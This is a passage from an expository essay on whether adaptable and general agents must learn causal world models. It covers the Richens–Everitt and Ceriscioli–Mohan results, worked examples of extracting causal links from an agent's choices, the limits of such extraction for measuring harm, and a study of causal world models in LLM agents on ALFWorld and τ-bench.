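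The 2024 theorem therefore shows that an adaptable forecaster must know a great deal about the causes of the weather, but not that an agent must know what its own actions change, because in these tasks the agent's actions change nothing relevant to its utility. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to mediated tasks, since they had excluded these mainly to simplify the proofs.

### An extension to mediated tasks

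In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), Ceriscioli and Mohan present a proof that adaptable agents must have learned a causal model of their environment even when their actions affect it. A worked example in their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), shows how an experimenter can extract part of such a model.

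The variables in the example are abstract, but they fit the question-answering system whose prediction can bankrupt a company. The system predicts survival or bankruptcy (D), investors stay or leave (X), and the company survives or goes bankrupt (Y). The system's utility is 1 if the prediction matches what happens and 0 otherwise. The company survives with probability 0.7 if investors stay and 0.1 if they leave. The experimenter does not know these two numbers, but can describe a change to the system and see what it predicts:

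1. The experimenter announces that investors will stay whatever the system predicts. The system predicts survival, which will be right 70 percent of the time.
2. The experimenter announces instead that the company will certainly go bankrupt. The system predicts bankruptcy.
3. The experimenter announces a mixture, in which investors will stay with probability q and the company will certainly go bankrupt with probability 1 − q. The system predicts survival when q is high and bankruptcy when q is low. By trying many values, the experimenter finds that the prediction switches at q = 5/7.
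4. At the switch, the two predictions are equally good. Let p be the unknown chance that the company survives if investors stay. A prediction of survival is right with probability qp, and a prediction of bankruptcy with probability 1 − qp. Setting these equal gives p = 1/(2q) = 0.7.

(The first workshop paper prints the utility as "D AND Y". Under that rule one of the two decisions is never worse than the other, so the agent would have no reason to switch. The later workshop version rewards a match.)

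The experimenter then repeats the procedure with investors who leave. The system predicts bankruptcy, so the mixture must now include a change that guarantees survival. The prediction switches at q = 5/9, which implies a 0.9 chance of bankruptcy and a 0.1 chance of survival. Since 0.1 differs from 0.7, there must be an arrow from investors to the company. The experimenter found this arrow and its probabilities from the system's predictions, without seeing data about any company.

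Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm works backwards from the utility node and applies this procedure to one variable at a time. They also describe two agents that share a goal but observe different things. If one adapts perfectly, an experimenter can use its choices to recover the environment's causal model and then compute the best policy for the other.

### What the agent's choices do not reveal

The procedure recovers how investors affect the company, but not how the prediction affects investors. In the first workshop paper, the algorithm omits from its output the probabilities for any variable that the decision directly affects, even though these probabilities describe the first step of every indirect effect the agent has. In the later workshop version, the experimenter has to know them from the start.

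A better algorithm could not fill this gap using the same information. The following two worlds, with invented numbers, differ only in how investors respond to the prediction:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors leave if the system predicts survival | 50% | 10% |
| Investors leave if the system predicts bankruptcy | 50% | 90% |
| A prediction of survival is right | 40% | 64% |
| A prediction of bankruptcy is right | 60% | 84% |

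In world 1, the company has a 60 percent chance of bankruptcy whatever the system predicts. In world 2, predicting bankruptcy raises that chance from 36 to 84 percent. The system predicts bankruptcy in both worlds, because that prediction is right 20 percentage points more often than a prediction of survival.

The best choice also stays the same in both worlds after any local intervention or mixture of them. Let r₀ be the chance that investors leave after a prediction of survival, and r₁ the chance that they leave after a prediction of bankruptcy. Predicting bankruptcy is better by

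0.6 × (r₀ + r₁) − 0.4

Only the sum of the two chances matters, and it is 1 in both worlds. A local intervention on investors changes r₀ and r₁ by the same rule, so the sum may change but remains equal across the two worlds. An intervention on the company changes the other numbers in the formula equally in both worlds. The system could therefore adapt perfectly to all these changes without knowing whether its predictions bankrupt companies.

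To distinguish the worlds, an experimenter needs something more, such as prior knowledge of how investors respond, or a change that affects their response to only one of the predictions. Ceriscioli and Mohan claim that a single adaptable agent is enough to recover the full causal model under certain conditions. According to Ceriscioli's 2026 summary of this work, what an experimenter can recover depends on the assumptions, including any prior causal knowledge. In the example above, those assumptions would have to include the fact that matters for harm.

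The theorems also don't cover side effects that don't affect the agent's utility. When Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, he has to know what makes the insurer pay, but he could adapt perfectly to every change in the insurer's rules without knowing that Alice's car is parked next door. Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm ignores variables like the car because they don't affect the agent's choices.

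Even for the variables it covers, the workshop algorithm requires the experimenter to know the full list of variables and the exact utility function. The list must include every common cause, and the agent must answer optimally every time. The running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 20 binary variables, one term in Ceriscioli and Mohan's estimate exceeds a trillion steps.

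For agents that act repeatedly, the result can also depend on which times the experimenter asks about. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a farm where rain saturates the soil for part of the year. An experimenter who asked about two days in the rainy season would find no sign that irrigation affects soil moisture, although it does in the dry season.

### Knowledge in behaviour and knowledge inside the agent

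Richens and Everitt prove that the agent has "learned a causal model" in the sense that an experimenter could compute the model from the agent's policy. The agent need not contain anything resembling a graph, or consult one when it chooses. In principle, a sufficiently large table listing the best action for every change would satisfy the theorem.

We have to examine a system to learn what it represents internally. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment with a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the model's internal activity, and when they altered it, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the model used the representation, but a board is much simpler than the people and institutions that most agents affect.

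The experimenter also tells the agent about each change, and this information comes from outside the ordinary graph. With mechanism nodes, we could draw it as an arrow from the changed variable's mechanism to the agent's policy. Richens and Everitt argue that assuming the agent is told does not weaken their conclusion, because adapting to an unannounced change is harder and requires at least the same knowledge. That seems right, but a deployed agent usually also has to discover the change.

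*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent can plan when its environment may change unannounced. The agent keeps a probability for every combination of current state and possible change, and plans with those probabilities. The paper proves that, for a limited number of steps, the planning problem keeps the mathematical structure that standard methods rely on. The agent starts with a causal model and a set of possible changes, so the paper shows how an agent could use causal knowledge but not how it could get that knowledge.

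Measuring harm requires more than the causal graph and probabilities that Richens and Everitt's theorem recovers. Counterfactual harm also depends on the functions and noise terms, which the theorem does not recover. In the medical trial whose results fitted three populations equally well, an agent that knew the survival rates could adapt perfectly without knowing whether the treatment kills patients who would otherwise have lived. Designers who extracted the agent's causal model would therefore need further assumptions to measure harm.

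### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goal and leave the environment unchanged. They prove that if an agent observes the whole state of its environment and can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals, an experimenter can estimate from its policy the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. These probabilities describe the immediate effects that Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop algorithm does not recover.

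The experimenter again looks for the point at which the agent's choice switches. The agent will repeat an action n times from the same state, and it chooses between two goals: getting a certain result at most k times, or getting it more than k times. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. If the action produces the result 70 percent of the time and n is 100, the choice switches when k is about 70. Dividing that k by n gives an estimate of the result's probability, which becomes more precise as n grows.

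In the bankruptcy example, the forecaster earns utility only for being right, whereas a general agent can also pursue goals that concern the investors themselves. To handle those goals, the general agent would have to know how often investors leave after each prediction, so its choices would differ between world 1 and world 2.

The 2025 paper also proves that myopic agents, which pursue only immediate outcomes, need no such model. Such an agent only has to know which action makes the desired result most likely at the next step. It behaves the same way whether that action succeeds 51 percent of the time or 99 percent, so an experimenter cannot recover the probability from its choices. A recommender that picks each article only for the next click could perform perfectly without knowing how its articles change users' tastes over a month. The tastes would still change, so an agent can cause indirect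 effects that it does not need to predict.

An agent can also know the next state's probabilities without knowing the whole causal graph. Suppose investors leave and the company goes bankrupt within a single step. The general agent has to know how often this combination follows each prediction, but not whether the investors' departure caused the bankruptcy. It would need to know this if the government guaranteed the company's debts, because it would then have to work out whether the company could survive without its investors.

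### When causal models help language-model agents

The theorems concern idealised agents and do not show whether adding a causal model improves an existing agent. Song and Cai (forthcoming, 2027) test this in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, using language-model agents that work in systems made of separate parts, such as the payment and shipping services of an online shop.

Song and Cai's method, Causal Compose, records how other parts of the system respond after the agent acts on one part. It looks for responses that recur with the same direction and delay, and joins the links it accepts into a causal graph. When the agent proposes an action, the method checks whether the necessary earlier steps have happened and predicts the consequences. It revises the action if it finds a problem, and compares the prediction with the result after the action is taken.

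They compared this method with several others on household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld and on customer-service tasks in a benchmark called τ-bench. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agents completed:

| | ALFWorld | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 42 | 38 | 18 |
| Model based on recorded sequences of events | 37 | 33 | 33 |
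| True causal graph supplied | 43 | 52 | 24 |
| Causal Compose | 50 | 55 | 39 |

Causal Compose scored 8 points higher on ALFWorld, 17 higher on retail and 21 higher on airline than an agent with no world model. Song and Cai emphasise its larger gains over the model based on recorded sequences, 12 points on ALFWorld and 22 on retail, but that model did worse than no world model on both tests.

Supplying the true causal graph raised the number of completed ALFWorld tasks only from 56 to 57 out of 134. The agents also needed help to use the graph. In a separate τ-bench comparison, highlighting the current goal without changing the graphs raised success from 45 to 75 percent for agents with the true graph, and from 45 to 60 percent for agents with a graph learned from experience. An agent may therefore have the causal path from its action to an indirect harm in its prompt and still fail to take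 it into account.

The sizes of these gains are uncertain. Song and Cai give no confidence intervals for the scores in the table, and they advise readers to treat such results as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings. Eight of their thirteen retail scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests the test may have contained only 21 tasks. If so, each task is worth almost 5 points, and the retail gap between Causal Compose and the true graph is less than one task.

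A simulation provides clearer evidence for the theory behind the method. Song and Cai added a hidden factor that influenced both the action and the outcome, so the outcomes observed alongside an action could differ from the outcomes the action caused. As they increased the factor's strength from zero to one, the average squared error of the sequence-based model rose from 0.04 to 16.3, while that of a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.04. The simulation doesn't show that such hidden factors explain the agents' failures in the shop or the household.

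Causal Compose may be vulnerable to the same problem, because it treats the agent's own past actions as interventions. Suppose a customer-service agent offers refunds mainly to customers who are already about to leave. In its records, departures would regularly follow refunds, even if refunds persuaded some customers to stay, so the agent could wrongly conclude that refunds make customers leave. Correcting this mistake would require offering refunds at random rather than collecting more of the same records.

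Song and Cai prove that, with enough tests, the method is likely to find every true link between parts of the system. But the rule they analyse accepts a link after a single successful test, and their theorem does not limit the number of false links in the learned graph. An agent whose graph contains false links might avoid harmless actions or blame the wrong action for a harm.

The τ-bench and ALFWorld scores measure how often agents completed their tasks, not what else the agents changed. An agent could use a better causal model to complete more tasks without avoiding any more harm, unless its objective gave it a reason to avoid harm.
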